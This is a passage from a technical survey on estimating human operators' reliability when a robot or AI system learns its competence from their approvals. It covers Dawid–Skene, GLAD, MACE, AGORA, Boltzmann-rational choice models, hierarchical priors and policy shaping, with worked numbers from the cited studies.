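Here *x* lists features such as visibility and traffic, and *w* holds the weight of each feature. The expectation step uses c(xᵢ) for each action instead of one shared *c*. The maximization step re-estimates the operators' error rates as before and also retrains the classifier, using the probabilities μᵢ as its labels.

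This classifier is the closest match in this literature to a robot learning where it should act autonomously. It predicts whether an action is good, after allowing for how each operator errs, whereas a competence-aware system predicts whether the operator will approve. If operator C approves everything at crosswalks, those approvals don't change the robot's estimated competence there.

The situation can also settle a split vote. In the example, an action that A rejected and B approved had a 0.5 probability of being good. With the same votes, that probability rises to 0.83 if the classifier puts the robot's competence at 0.95 in good visibility, and falls to 0.20 if the classifier puts it at 0.5 in fog.

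Raykar and colleagues tested the method on mammograms of 497 malignant and 1,618 benign cases, all confirmed by biopsy. They simulated five radiologists: two experts and three novices who did little better than chance. They evaluated each classifier by its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. A classifier trained on the biopsy results reached an AUC of 0.915. Their method reached 0.913 without using any biopsy results, while training on the majority vote gave 0.882. In a separate comparison, learning the classifier and error rates together gave 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave 0.884.

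The simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes, which favors the method. The method also seems to help with real radiologists, but unevenly. In a smaller test with four radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the classifier again did better than one trained on majority votes, with an AUC of 0.879 against 0.828. But the method's estimates of the true labels were hardly better than the majority's (0.944 against 0.937).

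The model assumes that each person's error rates are the same in every situation. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. For operators, the assumption could do real harm, because the model could count careless approvals late in the day as evidence of a more competent robot. *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010) lets a person's reliability vary with the case they are judging. This is more realistic, but it means that either a better robot or a worse operator could explain a run of approvals in the same situation.

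### Difficult actions

Operators may also disagree because an action is hard to judge. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add difficulty to the model in a method called GLAD. The probability that a person labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the person's skill and 1/β is the item's difficulty. An operator with α = 1.5 is right 95% of the time on an easy action with β = 2, but only 68% of the time on a hard one with β = 0.5. This could prevent an unfair comparison. If a company sends its hardest requests to its best operator, that person will make more mistakes than colleagues who see only routine ones.

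In one of the paper's simulations, 50 people labeled 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for a majority vote. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but at that ratio a majority vote would almost never fail, so the ratio is probably reversed.) When real people judged whether smiles were genuine or polite, GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of images, and a majority vote matched them on 72%.

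GLAD is poorly suited to careless approvers because it gives each person one skill for both categories. It cannot represent someone who is right about nearly all good actions and wrong about nearly all bad ones. When 80% of actions are good, operator C is right 78% of the time. If all actions were equally difficult, GLAD would assign C moderate skill and count C's approvals as evidence. The Dawid–Skene model, which has separate *g* and *b*, gives them no weight.

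*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) combines the two approaches. It extends a Dawid–Skene model to include each item's difficulty, how well the item separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess.

### Answers given without looking

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models inattention directly. For each answer, a hidden binary variable represents whether the person is trying. The model assumes that people who are trying always give the correct label, and that otherwise they draw a label from their own fixed distribution, regardless of the item.

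Let θ be the probability that an operator is trying, and ξ the probability that they approve when they are not. Then:

g = θ + (1 − θ)·ξ

b = (1 − θ)·ξ

The difference g − b equals θ, so an operator's discrimination is the share of requests they actually judge. MACE exactly describes the inattentive operator who approves half the requests unread, with θ = 0.5 and ξ = 1.

But MACE describes the lenient operator the same way, because that operator has the same *g* and *b*. It would estimate that someone who examined every request had ignored half of them. With only two possible answers, any operator whose *g* is at least as high as their *b* fits some pair of θ and ξ. The switch then reinterprets the two error rates, but the votes provide no evidence that the interpretation is right. With more possible answers, data could contradict the assumption, which implies, for example, that an inattentive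 person's wrong answers should follow the same habit whatever the true label is.

MACE also treats all true labels as equally common beforehand. A robot that is usually right would need a version that estimates *c*.

Hovy and colleagues tested how well θ correlates with people's true accuracy on three language tasks. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.91 when they built in the expectation that most people try either nearly always or hardly ever. A simpler measure, each person's average agreement with the others, had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.81. Without the expectation about effort, MACE's correlation fell to 0.44 on one task where almost everyone was right nearly all the time, probably because the answers did little to distinguish one person from another. A very good robot could create a similar problem, since careful and careless operators would both approve nearly everything it proposed.

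They also simulated pools of 20 people in which a varying number didn't try. MACE recovered the correct labels with fewer good annotators than a majority vote needed. It performed better with people who answered at random than with people who always gave the same answer, as an operator who approves everything does.

### Combining AI judges

The same methods now combine ratings given by AI systems. Developers often use large language models to judge other models' output, and these judges vary in quality, as people do. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, writes that most panels of AI judges average their ratings or take a majority vote. More elaborate methods appeared in 2025 and 2026, including some that weight each judge by its reliability and one that models how the judges' errors depend on each other.

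Ahn argues that the Dawid–Skene model fits this task badly for two reasons. It sorts items into a few classes, whereas the quality of a summary or a translation varies continuously. It also ignores the order of a rating scale. On a five-point scale it must estimate 20 separate probabilities for each judge, and a few hundred items provide only a few observations per probability.

AGORA instead gives each item a continuous quality, θ. The probability that a judge gives a rating of at least *k* is

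1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

The judge's discrimination, α, measures how strongly its ratings depend on quality. The thresholds, βₖ, set how high the quality must be for each rating, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. A five-point scale needs only five numbers per judge. AGORA also uses correlations between aspects of quality, such as coherence and relevance, so a rating of one can help estimate another.

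Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared each method's scores with human ratings. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the method ranked the items in the same order as the humans did. For each benchmark, the first figure is for samples of 50 items and the second is for all items.

| Method | SummEval (1,600 summaries) | Topical-Chat (360 replies) | WMT22 (19,725 translations) |
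|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| GLAD | 0.510 / 0.537 | 0.718 / 0.712 | 0.445 / 0.437 |
| MACE | 0.528 / 0.540 | 0.718 / 0.712 | 0.443 / 0.434 |
| AGORA, each aspect separately | 0.540 / 0.564 | 0.723 / 0.718 | 0.450 / 0.439 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

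With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene model does worse than a simple average on all three benchmarks, so its extra parameters add more error than they remove. With all the items, it does better than the average and comes close to AGORA. If AGORA treats each aspect separately, as Dawid–Skene does, its lead is at most 0.003. Ahn proves that when quality is continuous, the Dawid–Skene model can fall short of the best possible accuracy no matter how much data it has. On these benchmarks that shortfall appears to be tiny, and the model's main problem is small samples.

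A robot's approvals have only two possible answers, so both models need two numbers per operator and the saving in parameters disappears. Ahn proves that the models are equally efficient if quality also has just two levels. Continuous quality could still help to distinguish a lenient operator, who would have a low threshold and a high α, from an inattentive one, whose lapses would not depend on how bad the action was. The robot could not see this difference if it classed actions only as "good" or "bad". It would need enough other votes to estimate how bad each action was.

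### The practical obstacle in robotics

All these methods need several people to judge the same items. In one of the data sets that Raykar and colleagues used, ten people answered each of 800 questions. A robot usually has one operator, who sees each action once, so there is no agreement to measure. The algorithm still runs, but if its starting rates reproduce the observed approval rate, it returns them unchanged, whether they describe a careful operator or a careless one.

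Having several operators doesn't solve the problem if they work separate shifts and never judge the same action. Ibrahim and colleagues show that people need not all label everything, as long as each shares some items with enough others. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) extends this to some pairs of people who label no items in common. Suppose a day operator and a night operator never see the same request. The robot's owner could have one extra reviewer judge some of the day operator's requests, another judge some of the night operator's, and both reviewers judge some requests in common. The method can then calculate how the day and night operators' votes would have coincided.

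A learned model of the task can reduce labeling much further. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, combined an image classifier with a Dawid–Skene model and asked for another human label only where the risk of a mistake was still too high. In simulations with about 126,000 images, they reached 80% accuracy with 0.35 labels per image, so most images got no human label. A robot could likewise ask for a second opinion only when the correct answer is still uncertain after the first operator responds. But Liao and colleagues found that such methods look better when simulated workers err uniformly than when they have realistic patterns of confusion.

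Second opinions are also least informative about *b*, the rate at which an operator approves bad proposals, which matters most for safety. If 95% of proposals are good and three operators review 100 of them, only about five are bad. Even if the robot knew which five, each approval among them would change an operator's estimated *b* by 20 percentage points.

Under verified autonomy, the robot can get a second opinion by showing a request to several people before it acts, though this causes a delay. Getting a second opinion is much harder under supervision, because once one operator takes control, the situation changes and nobody can observe what another operator would have done. Reviewers could watch recordings afterwards, but how they judge a finished event at their desks may reveal little about how they would behave during the eighth hour of a shift.

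AI judges might supply the missing votes more cheaply, since a robot could send every request to several models as well as to its operator. But the models' mistakes would need to be reasonably independent. Ahn notes that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the choice of model, can shift labeling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. It recommends sampling several prompts and models to reveal this instability. But if a Dawid–Skene model treated five prompts to the same AI model as five independent operators, the AI model's consistency would wrongly count as evidence that it was right.

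## The view that approval is a noisy choice guided by a goal

The Dawid–Skene model gives an operator one false-approval rate for all bad actions, whether an action would scratch a wall or hit a pedestrian. It also needs several operators. A third view can work with one operator because it is based on that person's goals. It assumes that people tend to choose what serves their goals and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot can then infer the operator's goals from their choices.

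The usual version is the Boltzmann-rational model, which *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959. If option *i* has value Rᵢ to a person, the probability that they choose it is

P(i) = e^(β·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β·Rⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. Suppose a driver behind a parked truck values waiting at 1 and passing at 2. With β = 1 the driver passes 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time.

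### Reading feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* argues that this formula covers many kinds of feedback, including some that don't look like choices. To apply it, the robot needs the set of options the person could have chosen and a mapping from each option to the robot's own behavior, which the paper calls the *grounding*.

| Feedback | What the person could choose | What the robot infers |
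|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two behaviors | The chosen one is probably better |
| Demonstration | Any behavior they could have shown | The one they showed is probably among the best |
| Correction, such as pushing a robot arm | Any push | The path bent to fit this push is probably better than the paths other pushes would give |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is probably better than carrying on |
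| Reward or punishment | Either one | The behavior was probably better, or worse, than the person expected |

The robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also learn from which kind the person chose. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it presumably thought a nudge wasn't enough.

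According to the paper, the robot may be wrong about the options when nobody has listed them. This is a problem for supervision because the fourth row of the table counts doing nothing as a choice to let the robot carry on. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone, so for much of the drive she was not choosing whether to intervene.

### Why the exponential form?

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the Boltzmann formula from the idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would fit, so we follow the principle of maximum entropy and pick the most spread-out one, which assumes as little else as possible. The Boltzmann formula is the only solution, and ε determines β, with a larger ε giving a lower β. For example,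 the driver with β = 1 falls short by 0.27 on average.

This makes the formula a sensible default when we know little about someone's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes this way. If we know more about an operator, then by the same principle we should include that knowledge.

### Approval as a choice

An operator who gets a request can let the action proceed or block it. Let *U* be the value of proceeding minus the value of blocking. With two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

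P(approve) = σ(β·U)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An action is good if *U* is positive, meaning that the operator's own goal favors letting it proceed, and bad if *U* is negative.

A low β doesn't describe a careless operator who approves 97% of actions. At β = 0, the operator approves only 50%, as if tossing a coin.

The problem also arises for any positive β, because the formula then puts the probability of approving a bad action below 50%, and *b* therefore cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose the log shows 97% approval. Even an operator who approved every good action and half the bad ones would reach that figure only if 94% of the proposals were good, so a robot using this model would estimate its own competence at 94% or more. If the operator actually approves 97% of good and bad actions alike, the robot's true competence could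 be any value, including 50%.

### Adding leniency

The usual remedy for a constant tilt toward one answer is a constant term:

P(approve) = σ(β·U + α)

Here α is the operator's leniency. (GLAD and AGORA use the same Greek letters for other quantities.) An operator with no preference either way, U = 0, approves with probability σ(α), and is equally likely to approve or block when U = −α/β rather than when U = 0. The maximum-entropy argument supports adding α, because this model has the highest entropy among those that match both the operator's overall approval rate and how well the approvals serve the operator's goal.

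The table shows how often four operators would approve a good action, a slightly bad one and a very bad one.

| Operator | β | α | Good (U = 1) | Slightly bad (U = −1) | Very bad (U = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 38% | 18% |
| Lenient | 3 | 3 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Careless | 0 | 3.5 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The model can now represent the careless approver, who has a β near zero and a high α. The lenient operator also has a high α, but still blocks almost every serious mistake because their β is high.

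When a robot fits these two numbers to data, each reflects more than its name suggests. α reflects anything that pushes every answer the same way, such as habit, time pressure or a "yes" button that is easier to reach. It also reflects any constant error in the robot's estimate of *U*. If blocking an action is one unit worse for the operator than the robot estimates, because it holds up other work, an operator with β = 3 who judges every request correctly will appear to have a leniency of 3.

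β picks up anything that weakens the link between the answer and *U*. Poor eyesight and fatigue lower it, but so do good reasons that the robot doesn't model, such as visibility in the earlier crosswalk example.

### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

Neither number can describe the inattentive operator from earlier, who approves half the requests without reading them. That operator approves 50% of both slightly bad and very bad actions, but in the formula, the approval rate must fall as actions get worse unless β is zero.

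The alternative is to assume that a fixed share of answers has nothing to do with the action. In the notation of MACE, where θ is the probability that the operator is trying and ξ the probability that they approve when they are not:

P(approve) = θ·σ(β·U) + (1 − θ)·ξ

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) tests its learning method with this kind of noise, for example by replacing 10% of the feedback with answers drawn uniformly at random. The method learned more slowly with more noise. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) describe a related model in which the person reports the opposite of their choice with a fixed probability.

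The two kinds of noise differ most on very bad actions, where safety matters most. The careful operator in the table approves about one in 8,000 requests to take a very bad action. If 10% of that operator's answers were coin tosses, the rate would be one in 20. The two versions behave much more alike on routine good actions, which make up most of a competent robot's log, so the robot would have little data for telling them apart.

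### Why β needs a known reward

The robot usually doesn't know *U* either, and has to infer it from the same answers. The formula contains only the product β·U, so the robot can't tell a careful operator who cares little about the outcome from a noisy one who cares a lot. For example, an operator with β = 3 judging an action with U = 1 approves 95% of the time, and so does an operator with β = 1 judging an action with U = 3. More answers don't help, because doubling *U* for every action and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

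*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games, and adds that a wrong assumption about their rationality biases the scale of the inferred rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights a person puts on different considerations to add up to 1, which gives a definite β if the choices vary enough to reveal every weight. But if one operator cares twice as much as another about everything, both get the same weights under this convention, and the difference in how much they care appears as a difference in rationality.

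The scale doesn't matter for some purposes, such as ranking two routes by the operator's preference, because doubling both values leaves their order the same. The scale does matter if the robot has to weigh a possible accident against something in known units, such as the cost of an hour of supervision.

Leniency creates a second ambiguity. Adding a constant to every *U* and subtracting β times that constant from α leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so a lenient operator and a better set of actions can produce the same answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons, in a model where the noise can vary between responses. Comparisons alone don't determine the level or scale of the rewards, but adding two "anchor" questions per response, each about whether its value passes a threshold, determines both. An approval is similar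 to an answer to one of these questions, except that α shifts the threshold by an unknown amount.

To identify β, the robot needs choices that involve a known value. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between allocations that come with payments. One more unit of payment adds exactly β to the term inside σ, so varying the payments would reveal β.

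A calibration task does the same thing more directly. Someone tells the operator what to aim for, say 10 points for a delivery and minus 50 for entering a restricted area, so *U* is known, and asks them to approve or block a series of actions. Suppose the operator approves 95% of actions with U = 1 and 50% of those with U = −1. The log-odds of approval, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then 2.94 and 0. Since they equal β·U + α, β and α are both 1.47.

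The fitted formula then predicts that this operator would approve only 5% of actions with U = −3. But an inattentive operator who would approve half of those actions could have given the same answers, so the task should include some very bad actions to check the prediction. Applying the formula to the job also assumes that operators behave there as they do in the task, and many people are probably more careful when they know someone is scoring them.

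### Does fitting β help?

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a fitted β works better than the common practice of setting it to 1. Most of their experiments used simulated people who knew how much each color of square was worth on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot had to learn these values from demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. It fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known sets of values, then saw five more about an unknown set.

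When the simulated people were noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the default and about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did serious harm, while underestimating it did little.

Approvals show why. Suppose a robot thinks that a certain kind of action is equally likely to have U = 1 or U = −1. With α = 0, each approval multiplies the odds that it is good by e^β. If the robot assumes β = 3, three approvals raise the odds to about 8,100 to 1. If the operator's β is really 0.5, the odds should be only 4.5 to 1. The robot has become almost certain on weak evidence, and if the approvals were mistakes, it has learned the mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version: when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever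 β the robot assumes. (At β = 0 this is no comfort, since every other reward fits equally well.)

They therefore advise guessing a low β when in doubt. For a careless approver, this only delays the error. Approvals from someone who approves everything should leave the odds unchanged, but with β = 0.5 and no leniency term, 20 approvals in a row still raise them to about 22,000 to 1, and such a person will soon give 20.

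Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known sets of values. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. For each set of values, the robot fitted β to the feedback from the other four. This improved what it learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes anyway.

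Seven people is a small sample, but the result fits the common-sense view that the same person can be reliable at one kind of feedback and unreliable at another. A β fitted to an operator's unhurried approvals may therefore be too high for the same operator's overrides, which have to come within seconds. By their own argument, overestimating β is the dangerous error.

### Inferring skill and goals together

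A calibration task takes time, and a robot may have only ordinary behavior to learn from. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tried to infer a person's skill and preferences at once. The robot lists combinations of the two, calculates how likely each combination makes the observed behavior, and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule. (They use β for the inverse quantity, so in their paper a high β means a novice.)

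In simulation, people steered a robot through an environment with obstacles, preferred roads and areas to avoid. They differed in skill and in how much they cared about each kind of zone. After five drives, the robot had usually identified whether a person's skill was low, medium or high. Learning the person's preferences took about 15 drives. When the robot instead assumed the wrong skill level from the start, the regret of the preferences it learned was about 100 times as large.

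That figure makes the joint method look somewhat better than it is. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues deliberately picked the wrong skill level from a different group, and they included the true combination among the robot's hypotheses. When they left it out, the joint method's regret was about six times as large. They also fixed the scale of the preference weights by making them add up to 1. Without some such convention, the method could not have separated skill from strength of preference.

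They then applied the method to six real people, each of whom had marked out roads and restricted areas in a simulated warehouse and driven a robot through it once. Nobody knew these people's true skill or preferences, so the test could only show whether the estimates were plausible. They mostly were. For example, the two people with the longest and messiest drives were estimated to be the least skilled.

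One driver, user 07, took the second-shortest route and never entered a restricted area, yet also got a low skill estimate. To the robot, this drive could mean either that the driver was skilled and didn't care about using the preferred roads, or that the driver was unskilled and didn't care about avoiding restricted areas. The skill estimate was an average over the possibilities, so it didn't show that there were two very different explanations. A long run of approvals could similarly mean that the robot is good or that the operator is careless. An estimate halfway between the two could be wrong in both cases, so the robot should keep track of both explanations.

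The same approach works for habits other than skill. In an earlier simulation, Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot learn which screws a person considered short. Some people pointed to a borderline example and others to any short screw. The robot did better when it inferred each person's habit along with the cutoff, even if it started with a wrong estimate of how common each habit was. But the robot considered both habits possible from the start, and a robot that considers only attentive operators possible cannot discover an inattentive one.

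### What if the errors are systematic?

All these methods treat mistakes as noise around a correct judgment, but many human errors are consistently biased in one direction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option and then choose among them noisily. An operator who has never heard of black ice will approve every icy crossing rather than make random errors.

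Ghosal and colleagues reply that a fitted β can still approximate many biases. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β reduced the harm from the first two biases. On a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random, regret for people with both of these biases was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 when the robot had an exact model of the biases. The robot treated biased demonstrations as noisy, so it relied on them less.

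This is encouraging, but the exceptions are the cases closest to operator approval. Fitting β did not help when people were optimistic, and an operator who is too optimistic about outcomes will approve too much. The gain was slight and not significant for emergency stops by short-sighted people, which are the closest thing in the study to an override.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a harsher case. They trained language models on preferences between correct answers and answers that reflect a known bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, with labels set to favor the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two data sets, the model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before this training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. The result was nearly the same for β values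 of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.

The trade-off between β and scale probably explains why the value of β made so little difference. If nothing fixes the scale of the reward, the learned reward can stretch or shrink to cancel any fixed β. Ghosal and colleagues did fix the scale, so in their experiments β controlled how much weight the robot gave the feedback. The new result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it does show that a lower β doesn't solve the problem when most of the answers are wrong in the same direction. A negative β would have helped because it reverses the labels, and Hosseini and colleagues allow this for people who consistently prefer the worse option. But most operators are right about most things and wrong about a few, so reversing all their answers would make the labels worse.

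Horter and colleagues instead gave each answer its own β. An AI judge estimated the probability that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β. With the same labels, the model now got 67.6% of the questions right. When the researchers made biased answers win five times out of six, the model still got 53.5% right.

The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each kind of bias. Compared with the fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it did little better than chance. Applied to a robot, the method would need a judge that can tell which approvals look like mistakes, and a judge that good could itself review the robot's actions.

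Horter and colleagues also simulated the biased labels, and Ghosal and colleagues simulated most of their people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that methods tested only on simulated feedback may fail on the inconsistencies and biases of real people, and adds a study in which eight participants rated a robot's behavior. None of these experiments tested real operators approving or blocking a robot's actions over a working day.

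For an operator who approves too much, α is more useful than β because it can represent a steady bias toward "yes". It cannot represent a bias that appears only at icy crossings or late in a shift. A robot could let α and β vary by situation or by operator, but each addition gives the robot another way to explain the same approvals.

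## The view that each operator needs a separate model

Operators differ in skill, strictness and specialist knowledge, and the same person may be alert in the morning and tired by late afternoon. A robot that treats them as one average person will give some approvals too little weight and others too much. On this view, the robot should learn about each operator individually while it learns about its own competence.

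Developers of language models have faced the same choice. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that several of them treated all their human feedback as coming from a single teacher, even though they found that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Skill and strictness

Besides sensitivity, d′ = z(g) − z(b), signal detection theory gives each operator a *criterion*, k, which measures how strict they are:

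k = −(z(g) + z(b)) / 2

The parameter k is the position of the operator's cutoff for approval, measured in standard deviations from the point halfway between a typical good action and a typical bad one. It is positive for a strict operator and negative for a lenient one.

| Operator | g | b | d′ | k | An approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict expert | 84% | 2% | 3 | 0.5 | 37 |
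| Lenient expert | 98% | 16% | 3 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Careless approver | 97% | 97% | 0 | −1.9 | 1 |

The two experts are equally skilled, but their answers mean different things. The strict expert's approval is strong evidence that an action is good, and the lenient expert's rejection is equally strong evidence that it is bad. If the robot averaged all three people, it would get g = 93% and b = 38%, and every approval would multiply the odds that the action is good by 2.4. That is far too little for the strict expert and too much for the careless approver, whose approvals provide no evidence. Three approvals from the careless approver would still raise the odds 14-fold.

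Leniency isn't always a fault. Suppose approving a bad action is R times as costly as blocking a good one. If the operator's impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

k = ln(R·(1 − c)/c) / d′

With c = 0.8 and d′ = 3, the strict expert's cutoff is right if R is about 18, and the lenient expert's if R is about 0.9. The experts may differ only in how serious they think a mistake is, in which case a company could make their cutoffs more similar by telling them how serious it is.

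### Estimating an operator from a few answers

These formulas produce unreliable estimates when an operator has given few answers. An operator who has approved all five of the good actions they have seen would appear to have unlimited skill, because z(1) is infinite.

A hierarchical model avoids this by treating each operator as a member of a group. It estimates the group's average and spread together with each operator's rates, and pulls each operator's estimates toward the group average. The pull is stronger for operators who have given fewer answers.

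Suppose a company knows which of its robot's past actions were bad. Its operators approved 20% of them on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, fits this group if its two parameters are 2 and 8. Using it as a prior is like having already seen each new operator approve two bad actions and reject eight. The estimate for an operator is then

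b = (2 + bad actions approved) / (10 + bad actions judged)

A new operator who has approved three of four bad actions gets an estimate of 5/14, or 36%. A veteran who has approved 75 of 100 gets 77/110, or 70%. Both have a raw rate of 75%, but the new operator may just have been unlucky.

The pull is weaker when the operators differ more. If their rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the prior would carry the weight of about 1.6 past answers instead of 10, and the estimate for the new operator would be 60%.

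The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose that nine operators in ten approve 10% of bad actions, and the tenth approves 97%. The average is still close to 20%, but no operator is near it. If a new operator approves three bad actions in a row, the odds are about 100 to 1 that this person belongs to the careless tenth. The Beta prior above would put their false-approval rate at only 38%, because it gives almost no probability to rates as high as 97%. MACE's prior on effort guards against the same problem.

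Pooling makes better use of a few answers, but the company still has to know which actions were bad. It could learn from a log of approvals alone that one operator approves more than colleagues who get similar requests, but not which of them is right.

### Teachers whose reliability the robot can check

A robot that learns by trial and error gets some evidence of its own from the rewards it collects. Researchers have combined this evidence with feedback from a person, whom they usually call a teacher or trainer.

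Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had a program learn simple versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger while a simulated teacher labeled its moves "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods converted such labels into rewards, and someone had to choose how large the rewards should be. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as a direct comment on whether the move was the best one. They assumed that the teacher knows the best move but that noise corrupts some of the labels, so that a label is correct with probability C, the *consistency*. If a move has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the labels for that move imply that it is the best one with probability

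C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With Δ = 2, this is 94% if C = 0.8, but only 60% if C = 0.55. The program multiplies what it learns from the labels by its own estimate of which move is best, which it bases on the game's rewards.

With perfect labels for every move, this method, called Advise, raised the total reward over 300 games by 77% of the maximum in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, compared with learning without a teacher. The best of three other methods raised it by 58% and 16%. When only 55% of labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as a program with no teacher, and the other three did worse.

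The program needs a value for C, which Griffith and colleagues supplied. With a true value of 0.8, the program learned little from the labels when it assumed 0.55, and it learned faster when it assumed 1.0 than when it assumed the true value. This seems to contradict the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating a person's reliability is the dangerous error, but the program in these games also learned from rewards, which probably limited the damage from wrong labels. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to bad choices, especially when feedback is rare.

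*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes C as a coarse way to account for human error. In the notation used here, g = C and b = 1 − C, so the criterion k is zero for everyone. Like GLAD, this model therefore can't represent leniency. The careless approver is 78% accurate when 80% of actions are good. If a robot used that accuracy as C, five of that person's approvals would raise the odds about 600-fold.

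Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several trainers and had the program estimate each one's C as it learned. Their method uses the same EM algorithm as Dawid and Skene, but with the program's own experience as a check on each trainer. For each move, it alternates between two steps:

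1. Combine the trainer's labels with the rewards so far to get P, the probability that the move is the best one.
2. Re-estimate C as the expected share of correct labels: (P × "right" labels + (1 − P) × "wrong" labels) / all labels.

If P is 0.9 and the trainer gave three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, the new estimate is (2.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7. The program then averages over the situations it encounters, gradually discounting older evidence so the estimate can follow a trainer who changes.

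Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The trainers' consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and all eight estimates converged to the true values. The program learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone, and faster than one with no trainers. A trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the program learned to reverse the less consistent trainer's labels.

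With small changes, the method could estimate *g* and *b* separately and so detect leniency. It also treats the rewards as a guide to the truth, which is a harder problem. Yamagata and colleagues point out that a low estimate may mean that the trainer is unreliable or that the reward is badly designed. An operator who blocks icy crossings would look unreliable to a robot whose rewards don't account for ice. They suggest that a manager investigate low estimates, which seems wiser than letting the robot discount the operator automatically.

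### Specialists

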